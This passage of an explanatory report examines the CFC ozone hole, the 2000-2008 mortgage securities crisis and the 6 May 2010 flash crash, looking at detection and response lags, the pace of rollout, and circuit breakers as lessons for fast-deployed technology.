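Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole. Some blamed changes in air circulation, and others blamed natural chemistry. Aircraft flying from Chile settled the question that season. On 23 August they found high levels of ClO over Antarctica but almost normal ozone, since the sun had only just returned. On 16 September, the day governments adopted the treaty, another flight found that about two-thirds of the ozone inside the ring of winds was gone, and that ozone was low wherever ClO was high.

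Evidence of ozone loss in the northern hemisphere led governments to strengthen the treaty. Statistical reviews in 1985 had found no significant loss there. Rowland and his colleague Neil Harris re-examined a Swiss record that began in 1931, treating each calendar month separately, and found that ozone in several autumn and winter months had fallen since 1970. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. Rowland credits this result and the Antarctic hole with rapidly changing CFC producers' attitudes. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

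CFC sales began in 1930. The detection lag was 44 years if it ended with Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, or 55 years if it ended with the 1985 Halley Bay paper. Industrial countries stopped general production of CFCs in 1996, 22 years after the 1974 paper.

### Did slow growth limit the damage?

Forty years of gradual growth in CFCs produced no warning because nobody measured them in the open air between 1930 and 1971. Spreading sales across countries had helped with thalidomide, but it did not help with CFCs because every country released them into the same atmosphere. About 95% of CFC-11 came from the northern hemisphere, but the worst ozone damage appeared over Antarctica.

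Slow growth did help by giving unrelated research time to mature. If production had doubled every two and a half years after 1950 instead of every five, it would have reached its 1974 level in about 1961, nine years before Crutzen's first warning and a decade before Lovelock's voyage. The ozone hole might then have opened before anyone understood the chemistry that caused it.

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995), who shared that year's chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, made a similar point about the choice of chemical. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, atom for atom. He concluded that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would probably have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before chemists knew how to identify the problem. Midgley's team knew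 none of this when it chose chlorine. On this account, the world escaped partly by luck, and a slow rollout would have protected it much less against the more potent chemical.

The 1974 warning also limited the damage. Production had grown by about 11% a year in the decade before it, and another thirteen years at that rate would have made production in 1987 about four times its actual level. Some of the slowdown might have happened anyway as markets filled up, but the restrictions on spray cans and consumers' worries clearly contributed.

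Even so, holding production steady was far from enough. In the early 1970s the air held about seven years' worth of CFC-11 emissions at the rate of the time. Because the gas lasts 50 years on average, it would stop accumulating under constant emissions only when the air held fifty years' worth. Freezing emissions in 1974 would therefore have allowed the concentration to rise about sevenfold over the following century or more. Keeping the concentration constant would have required an immediate emissions cut of about 86%. Morone and Woodhouse's condition that people can correct errors promptly did not hold for such a long-lived gas.

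*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world without the treaty's controls, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grows by 3% a year. Global ozone falls 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Polar losses last all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

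Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also accounted for the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. They found that without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases.

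Both simulations assume that nobody acts for most of a century, even as the ozone disappears. They measure the value of eventually stopping, but provide little evidence of how much the slow start was worth. The sudden tropical collapse still matters to anyone who hopes to learn from early damage, because three decades of stable measurements there after 2020 would have given no sign of it.

### Harm after the ban

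Nobody has a practical way to remove CFCs from the atmosphere. Based on the lifetimes Rowland gives, about 46% of the CFC-11 and 68% of the CFC-12 released in 1987 are still in the air in 2026. The committed harm therefore lasts for generations, whereas thalidomide's ended within about nine months of the last tablet.

Enforcing the ban also depended on detection. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, and its concentration in the atmosphere was falling. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and traced at least part of the increase to eastern Asia. Later work attributed much of it to eastern China, where investigators found factories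 using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. By 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Scientists took between five and six years to notice and confirm this second release, compared with more than forty for the first. They had monitoring stations around the world and knew how fast the concentration should fall if countries were keeping the rules. The signal was still indirect, because the concentration kept falling, only more slowly than expected. Foam made during those years will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades.

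Recovery is slow and hard to see from one year to the next. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its peak ozone deficit was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds, and estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) quotes Suzanne Paulson, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thinks the healing has been slower than scientists predicted and cautions against reading much into any single year.

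The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

A gap in the treaty may delay recovery. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an April 2026 study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. The study estimates that leaks at current rates could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies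 recovery around 2066 without the delay, much later than the assessment's 2040 for the world outside the poles, so the study and the assessment probably define recovery differently.

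## Mortgage securities, 2000 to 2008

American mortgage lenders had a record of every loan they made and every payment they received, whereas nobody measured CFCs in the open air for forty years. In the early 2000s, lenders lent heavily to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit histories. Banks turned most of these loans into securities and sold them around the world, often with the highest credit rating. When house prices fell, the securities helped bring down some of the largest American financial firms, and a deep recession followed. By January 2011, about four million families had lost their homes, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up.

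Some of the conduct was fraudulent, so the case fits the definition of an expert-made disaster less well than thalidomide or CFCs. But hardly anyone involved wanted a collapse, and several of the firms that built the securities lost billions on them.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

A bank typically bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold bonds that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. It divided the bonds into layers called tranches. Payments went to the top tranche first, and losses fell on the bottom tranche first. Investors in the lower tranches accepted that risk in return for higher interest.

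Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), graded each tranche separately. The top tranche could earn the highest grade, AAA, even if every loan in the pool was risky, as long as the tranches beneath it were large enough to absorb the likely losses. In a typical subprime deal, the agencies rated 80% to 95% of the value AAA.

This protection works well only if the loans default independently. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans of $100,000 each. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a default costs the investors half the loan. The bank sells a bottom tranche of $1 million, a middle tranche of $1 million and a top tranche of $8 million.

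If defaults are independent, about ten loans fail and the pool loses $500,000, which is half the bottom tranche. The middle tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans fail, which happens in fewer than one pool in a thousand. The top tranche loses money only if more than 40 fail, which practically never happens.

Now suppose defaults depend on house prices. There is a nine-in-ten chance that prices rise and 5% of borrowers default, and a one-in-ten chance that prices fall and 55% default. The average default rate is still 10%, so each loan is as risky as before.

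| | Independent defaults | Prices rise (9 in 10) | Prices fall (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of defaults | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Loss to the pool | $500,000 | $250,000 | $2,750,000 |
| Bottom tranche ($1 million) | Loses half | Loses a quarter | Loses everything |
| Middle tranche ($1 million) | No loss | No loss | Loses everything |
| Top tranche ($8 million) | No loss | No loss | Loses $750,000 |

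The top tranche has gone from almost no risk to a one-in-ten chance of losing about 9% of its value, although nothing about any single loan has changed.

Banks found the tranches below AAA hard to sell, so they pooled those too and divided the new pool into tranches. Most of the value of the resulting collateralized debt obligation (CDO) could again earn a high rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the models behind these products assumed that better results elsewhere would offset losses in one region. In the example, 100 middle tranches from 100 different pools would almost never fail together if defaults were independent. But if a national fall in house prices hits every pool, all 100 lose everything, and the AAA tranche of the CDO is worthless.

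The rating agencies applied the same few models to thousands of deals, so one wrong assumption about house prices distorted all the ratings at once, much as identical copies of an AI model would all make the same mistake. An investor who spread money over fifty AAA securities was still exposed to the same error in every one.

In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day, with a total value of $869 billion. It later downgraded 83% of them. These figures come from the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, as reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* from the commission's June 2010 hearing. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

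### Lending doubles every sixteen months

Subprime lending grew from $37 billion in 1990 to $625 billion in 2005, about a quarter of all new mortgage lending that year, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff study by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Most of the growth came after 2001. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2008) uses a database that covered more than half of the subprime market. The values below for 2002 to 2005 are the number of loans multiplied by the average loan size.

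| Year of loan | Subprime loans in the database | Value, $ billion | Loans with full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 452,000 | 57 | 77% |
| 2002 | 737,000 | 107 | 70% |
| 2003 | 1,258,000 | 206 | 68% |
| 2004 | 1,911,000 | 344 | 66% |
| 2005 | 2,274,000 | 455 | 63% |
| 2006 | 1,772,000 | 375 | 62% |
| 2007 | 316,000 | 69 | 67% |

From 2001 to 2005 the value of new loans doubled about every sixteen months, compared with every five years for CFC production after the war. Banks securitised 54% of subprime loans in 2001 and 75% in 2006, and the value of CDOs that the agencies rated rose from $57 billion to $320 billion a year over the same period.

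Lenders also required less documentation and smaller down payments. In a loan without full documentation, the borrower did not have to prove income and savings in the usual way. The commission's staff reported that the typical subprime home buyer, counting second mortgages, borrowed 90% of the price of the house in 2003 and the full price from 2005.

### How rising prices hid bad loans

Borrowers who cannot afford a mortgage usually keep up the payments for some months before defaulting. Most subprime loans of the period also had a rate that was fixed for the first two or three years and could then rise, so the largest payments came well after the loan was made.

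Rising house prices hid the problem for much longer than that. Suppose a family buys a house for $200,000 entirely with borrowed money and then falls behind. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can sell it or take out a bigger loan and repay the old one in full, so the lender records no loss. If the house is worth $180,000, neither a sale nor a new loan will cover the debt, and the lender loses money on the same loan to the same family.

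Until 2006 only about 1% of American mortgages were 90 days or more overdue. Just before the crisis, borrowers in California, Arizona, Nevada and Florida, where house prices had risen most, were late less often than borrowers elsewhere. By 2009 the rate of serious delinquency in those four states was about twice that in the rest of the country. Late payments before the crisis were therefore a misleading guide to where the most dangerous lending was.

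Demyanyk and Van Hemert tried to remove the effect of house prices. They estimated, month by month, the chance that a loan would fall at least 60 days behind, given the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, local house prices, unemployment and other factors. They treated whatever these factors could not explain as the quality of that year's loans. They found that quality fell every year from 2001 to 2007. Loans from 2001 had looked among the worst because interest rates were high and house prices grew slowly, but after the adjustment they were the best.

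When Demyanyk and Van Hemert repeated the analysis using only data up to the end of 2005, they found the same steady decline and concluded that a simple statistical exercise could have detected the problem long before the crisis. This is good evidence that the information existed, but they circulated their first draft in October 2007, when they already knew what had gone wrong. An analyst in 2005 would have had to choose that test from many others, then persuade people who were making money that a measure nobody used was more reliable than on-time payments.

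Even the Federal Reserve was looking at the wrong measure. In August 2007 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been fairly stable. That was true of all such loans together, but fixed-rate loans had become less popular, so a growing share of them were older loans, which hid the unusually bad results of those made in 2006.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) goes too far in arguing that falling house prices revealed the bad loans but did not cause the defaults. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that weak house prices were the one measured factor that contributed substantially to the poor performance of loans from 2006 and 2007. The decline in loan quality made the loans depend on rising prices, and the fall in prices then caused defaults.

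### Warnings before 2007

Some warnings came from inside the industry. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that executives at Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, recognised in September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences". Less than a year later they noted that some loans could also ruin the firm, but they kept making them. Banks that bought loans to package into securities checked samples and knew that a significant share did not meet the lenders' own standards, but they sold the securities without telling investors.

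Regulators had warnings too. Banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud grew twentyfold between 1996 and 2005. The Federal Reserve heard about abusive lending from many sources. The commission called the Fed the one body with the power to set prudent standards for all mortgages, but the Fed did not use that power in time.

Economists disagreed about the larger danger, a housing bubble. In 2005 Robert Shiller and Paul Krugman argued that there was one, while three other economists wrote in a leading journal that they saw little evidence of one at the end of 2004. An official who wanted to wait could cite respectable economists, and only a fall in prices could prove that there had been a bubble.

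### From the first failures to Lehman

House prices peaked in the spring of 2006. Subprime lenders began to fail that December, and 22 had closed by late February 2007, according to the US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In June two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed because of their mortgage investments. Federal Reserve officials discussed the collapse but regarded the funds as relatively unusual, although many others held the same kind of security. Throughout that summer Bernanke and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, assured the public that the trouble would be contained.

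S&P issued over 1,500 new ratings in the first week of July 2007. Within days, S&P and Moody's downgraded hundreds of subprime securities, and the market for them collapsed. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

The New York Times (2008) followed one Goldman Sachs pool that held $338 million of second mortgages. Moody's and S&P rated its safest tranche, of $165 million, AAA on 17 August 2006. Eight months later, Moody's warned of a possible downgrade. It cut the tranche to the lowest investment grade a year after the original rating, and to junk that December. By late 2008 nobody traded it.

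New subprime lending had almost stopped by the second half of 2007 because investors would no longer buy the loans. If the detection lag began with the loans of 2001 and ended with the failures of early 2007, it lasted about six years, and the response lag lasted only months. But the bad loans remained, as did the securities backed by them, which banks had often bought with money borrowed overnight.

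In March 2008 the government helped to rescue Bear Stearns, days after the chief securities regulator had said he was comfortable with the capital of the big investment banks. On 6 September it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages, over 40% of the American total. Nine days later it let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day it rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that these inconsistent decisions worsened the panic. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives contracts could affect other firms.

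### Did they know?

The remedy for the delay depends on its cause. Better measurement would have helped if experts did not know the loans were bad, but it would have changed little if they knew and were paid to continue.

Former managers at Moody's gave the commission strong evidence that incentives influenced ratings. The bank that created a security chose the agency and paid for the rating, so an agency that refused a deal lost the fee to a competitor. Eric Kolchinsky, who oversaw ratings of subprime CDOs, testified that his managers complimented him when he declined to rate a deal in 2000. In his later post he managed to refuse only one deal, and the banker got two AAA ratings from other agencies. His colleague Mark Froeba described analysts who lost their jobs for identifying risks. Moody's revenue rose from $600 million in 2000 to $2.2 billion in 2007, but Gary Witt, another former manager,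 said the CDO unit never had enough staff.

Other evidence fits this account. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks looked for the most lenient agency. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that the interest rates on subprime loans depended more and more on how much of the house's value the borrower owed. The banks that packaged the loans largely set those rates, so to some extent they knew that lending a large share of a house's value was becoming riskier.

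The investor Warren Buffett, whose company was the largest shareholder in Moody's, gave the commission the opposite view. He said that almost everyone, himself included, had believed house prices could not fall dramatically. The losses partly support him, because executives who understood what they held would presumably have sold it. By October 2008 Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion on CDOs, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. HousingWire's *Merrill hid $30.4 billion in mortgage securities* reports that Merrill's chief executive was startled to learn that his firm had $30.4 billion of mortgage securities.

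Incentives and ignorance can both explain the failure, but for different people. Brokers, loan buyers and rating analysts could see that the loans were getting worse, but their pay depended on the number of deals, and each firm expected to pass the risk to the next. Senior managers could have stopped the business, but they saw high ratings and rising profits. Few people expected house prices to fall nationwide. Incentives best explain why warnings about individual loans had little effect, while ignorance explains more of the failure to see that the AAA tranches were also exposed.

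Countrywide's executives could stop their own lending, so their detection lag ended in 2004. The next three years were response lag, which a faster alarm would not have shortened.

### Was the rollout slow, and did that limit the harm?

Six years was enough time to notice bad loans, but lending grew so quickly that the time helped little. Nearly three-quarters of the money in Demyanyk and Van Hemert's database was lent from 2004 to 2006. If someone had run their test at the end of 2005 and stopped subprime lending at once, that would have prevented only about 28% of the lending in the database, although that 28% included the loans that failed fastest.

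Stopping the lending at any point would also have exposed the problems in earlier loans. Struggling borrowers needed new loans to repay the old ones, and easy credit helped push up the house prices that made refinancing possible. The growth in lending therefore hid the harm it was causing. A slower expansion would probably have led to smaller price rises and earlier defaults, which would have cost less. This favours slow rollout, although the mortgage market did not expand slowly.

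Late recognition caused damage of its own here, unlike with thalidomide or CFCs. By the middle of 2008, AAA mortgage securities issued in 2007 were selling for about half their face value, but the eventual losses were far smaller. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics institute, reports Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig's finding that losses on all privately issued mortgage securities through 2013 totaled under $350 billion, about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. The AAA tranches lost 2.3% on average. Ospina and Uhlig doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

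Their figures weaken the idea that most AAA securities were worthless, but they do not show that the system was safe. The big investment banks had very little capital relative to their assets, and a firm with $1 of capital for every $30 of assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose 3.4% of their value. When the agencies downgraded thousands of securities at once, lenders could not tell which firms held the worst ones, and refused to lend to many firms that might have survived. The same losses would have been much easier to absorb if they had been recognised gradually from 2003 onwards.

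The payments that investors received up to 2013 also followed enormous government intervention. Besides the rescues, Congress authorised $700 billion in October 2008 to support the financial system, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. The panic after Lehman's failure suggests that further bankruptcies would have made the losses much larger, though nobody can know for certain. Public money probably limited the harm far more than the pace of the lending did.

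The rescues protected the financial system better than they protected borrowers. Many homeowners could have kept their homes with lower payments, but investors all over the world now owned pieces of each loan. The commission found that this complexity made it harder to change the loans' terms.

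## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Traders soon called it the flash crash. Subprime lending, by contrast, grew for about six years before investors stopped it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), who studied the day's trading by the millisecond, call the crash unique in the history of American share markets.

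The flash crash is a clear case of machine-speed action, meaning automated action that runs faster than a person can review each step. An automatic rule also ended the worst of the crash.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their final findings, listed on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, which lasted minutes.

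### The afternoon, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Buyers and sellers post their offers in an electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and a computer matches them.

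Traders were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or duration. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues of every E-mini account that traded that week, quotes at length the joint report's account of what followed.

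| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency traders and other buyers take the first contracts. |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply. High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they bought earlier. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their holdings rise by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of offers to buy remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computer pauses trading. |
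| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the fall. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long.

Individual shares were hit harder than the futures. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level. When prices fell, those orders reached a market with few buyers. Some were matched with placeholder bids of a cent a share, which dealers had never expected anyone to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

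The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, which they could do because a share trade is a record that an exchange can void. But the 60% cutoff was arbitrary. An investor whose $40 share sold for $15 got it back, while one whose share sold for $17 did not. Cancellation also hurt traders who had bought during the crash and sold something else to offset the risk, because it undid the purchase but not the sale. A firm that expects this has less reason to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

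### How selling led to more selling

The sell program did exactly what its owner had asked. The trouble came from how its instruction combined with other firms' programs:

1. The program sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of them. They did not want to hold them, so they sold them again, often to one another.
3. Each resale added to the volume of trading.
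4. Higher volume made the program sell more in the next minute.
5. As prices dropped, some firms' systems automatically stopped trading or offered to buy less, so each sale pushed the price down further.
6. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. That carried the fall into the stock market.

Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the following minute, counting resales. The program then sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts, so the loop in steps 1 to 4 reinforces itself when *m* is above about 11. If *m* is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 more, and the extra selling dies away. If *m* is 15, each sale leads to 1.35 more, and the program's sales grow about fifteenfold in nine minutes. In a real market *m* changes constantly and volume also rises for other reasons, but the model shows how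 an instruction that is harmless in a calm market can become dangerous when traders are nervous.

Over the three previous days, about 99 E-mini contracts changed hands each second. If trading had continued at that rate, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but it took less than twenty minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours because its traders had used methods that also took price and time into account.

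One of the report's lessons, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of plentiful buyers when a market is under stress. On 6 May, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands more than once.

### Why nobody stepped in

Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate on behalf of the CME that, in the last part of the fall, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. These sales, worth about $58 million, lowered the price of the whole index by about 1.2% before a person could have read the new price, let alone acted on it.

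The whole steep fall lasted four and a half minutes, long enough to notice but hardly long enough to understand. The exchange does not publish traders' identities, so nobody watching could tell whether the selling came from one fund protecting itself or from many people who had heard terrible news from Greece. The right response depended on which it was, because prices ought to fall if the news was real.

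The fund company's own staff were in a better position to stop the sales because they knew about the order and could have cancelled it at any time in the nine minutes before prices began to drop steeply. But the program was following its instructions, and other traders were absorbing the sales until 2:41. Someone would have had to be unusually alert to cancel the order then, but a person could have reacted in time.

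### The five-second pause

The exchange's automatic rule was called Stop Logic. Before completing a trade, the CME's computer checked whether a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction. If so, trading paused for five seconds, though traders could still add, change or withdraw orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

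The E-mini reopened at about 1,056.5 points and then rose by more than 40, according to testimony published by CME Group. The sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the five and a half minutes after trading resumed, nearly three times as fast. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had returned, so the amount of selling alone cannot explain the crash.

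It is hard to know from a single crash how much the pause helped. Prices had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have come back anyway. Still, the evidence that the pause helped is about as good as one event can provide. Prices began to recover within seconds of it, after minutes of decline, and the rule was designed to give buyers time to post offers.

Although the rule stopped trading within a second of the final plunge, that was thirteen minutes after the program started and more than four minutes after prices began to fall steeply. The rule responded only to sudden price moves, so a 5% decline in smaller steps did not trigger it. It also covered only the futures market, so it did not apply to most of the share trades at absurd prices.

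The five-second pause helped because the fall was an error. Most of the companies in the index were worth about as much at 2:45 as at 2:30, and buyers needed only a moment to act on that. A similar pause would not have rescued the mortgage securities of 2007, because the loans behind them were bad.

### The dispute over causes

The joint report attributed the crash to the large sale, in a market already short of buyers, and to the way other automated programs reacted to it. Some people found this hard to accept because the program was meant to account for no more than 9% of trading in the E-mini, one of the busiest contracts in the world.

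According to Kirilenko and colleagues, most of the trading in a busy market comes from firms that buy and soon sell again, and these firms can absorb only a little net selling. They examined more than 15,000 accounts and identified the 16 most active of these intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. But from 2:32 to the pause, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. That gap nearly equals the 35,000 contracts the program had sold by then, which suggests that without the program the two groups would have roughly balanced.

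The study also tested whether high-frequency traders panicked. It measured how their holdings changed with price, second by second, over the three previous days, and found almost no difference in that pattern during the fall. The market makers' pattern did change, and some of them stopped trading. This partly clears the high-frequency traders, but their usual trading was not harmless, because it included selling about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while the price was dropping further. The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how offers to buy disappeared from the order book.

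Five years later the US government accused someone else, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport. The CFTC announced charges against him on 21 April 2015. According to the complaint, CFTC (2015), Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each priced a step above the last, without intending to complete them. This practice, called spoofing, would lead other traders and their programs to expect heavy selling and lower their own prices, and Sarao could profit from the movement.

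The criminal complaint, quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, said that Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini book for more than two hours on 6 May. Sarao later admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail, in return for what the government described as extraordinary help in identifying other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

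Sarao's admission of manipulation does not prove that it caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it, and they supported the official account of the large sale. The timing supports their finding, since the orders came off the book at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. Sarao also used the same methods on other days without causing a crash. His orders may have made the market more fragile by frightening away buyers earlier in the afternoon, and what prosecutors alleged was closer to this than the headlines suggested.

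The large sale was not enough to cause the crash by itself either, since the same company had completed one before without trouble. The crash most likely resulted from a combination of a nervous market, a badly designed order and firms with little capacity to hold contracts, and Sarao may have contributed.

Everyone saw prices collapse immediately, but people took five years to detect and stop Sarao's spoofing. His attempts to manipulate the market continued until April 2015, although the exchange's records contained every order and a code identifying the trader who placed it. Trading at machine speed produced so much data that the harm was hidden in it.

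### Thousands of smaller crashes

Most price collapses at machine speed never reach the news. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched records of American share trading from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a share's price moved down at least ten times before moving up, and lost more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day.

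The number of events rose sharply at durations below about a second. Johnson and colleagues link this to the limits of human reaction, since even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in trouble. They argue that on shorter timescales only machines are responding to one another, and markets behave differently.

The count is solid evidence that extreme movements often begin and end before anyone can respond, but their cause is less certain. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, 2012) attributed most of the brief crashes it examined to a type of large order that buys or sells through several price levels on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. On that account, many of the crashes came from single badly executed orders and not from programs reacting to each other. Most also reversed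 at once and affected only one share. They show that small errors at machine speed are common and usually cause small losses, which makes the rare large loss harder to predict.

### Price limits and 24 August 2015

On 6 May 2010 the stock markets already had a circuit breaker, introduced after the crash of 1987. It would stop trading if the Dow Jones index fell 10% before 2:30 p.m. The flash crash did not trigger it because the fall was slightly less than 10% and happened slightly after 2:30 p.m.

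Regulators added a halt for individual shares in June 2010. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to more shares and funds (Misunderstood Finance). Because the halt began only after a bad trade had happened, a single mistyped order could stop trading in a healthy share. An advisory committee proposed replacing the halts with price bands (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

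Exchanges began introducing the bands in April 2013. For a large company's shares, they normally prevent any trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The first severe test came on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The Dow dropped more than 1,000 points soon after the market opened. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, did worst. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, while the index itself fell about 5%.

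The price bands contributed to the problem. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its shares because arbitrage traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the shares. With many shares halted or slow to open, those traders could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves while buying it. Halts in the funds also kept them out. Some halts blocked the recovery, because the upper band triggered them as prices rose back to normal. Each rule made sense for a single share, but nobody had designed the rules to work across hundreds of linked shares.

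The market-wide breaker has a better record. Regulators lowered its first threshold to 7% in 2013, and the breaker stopped trading for fifteen minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although prices kept falling on some of those days because the bad news was accurate.

China's market-wide circuit breaker failed within a week. From January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The two limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the second one stopped them. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

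Circuit breakers work best when the limit gives traders no reason to rush their trades before it is reached, and when linked markets stop and restart together. They also need a measure that shows the harm as it happens. Price does this for a crash, but it would not have revealed Sarao's spoofing, and it did not protect the trading firm Knight Capital from its own faulty software in 2012.

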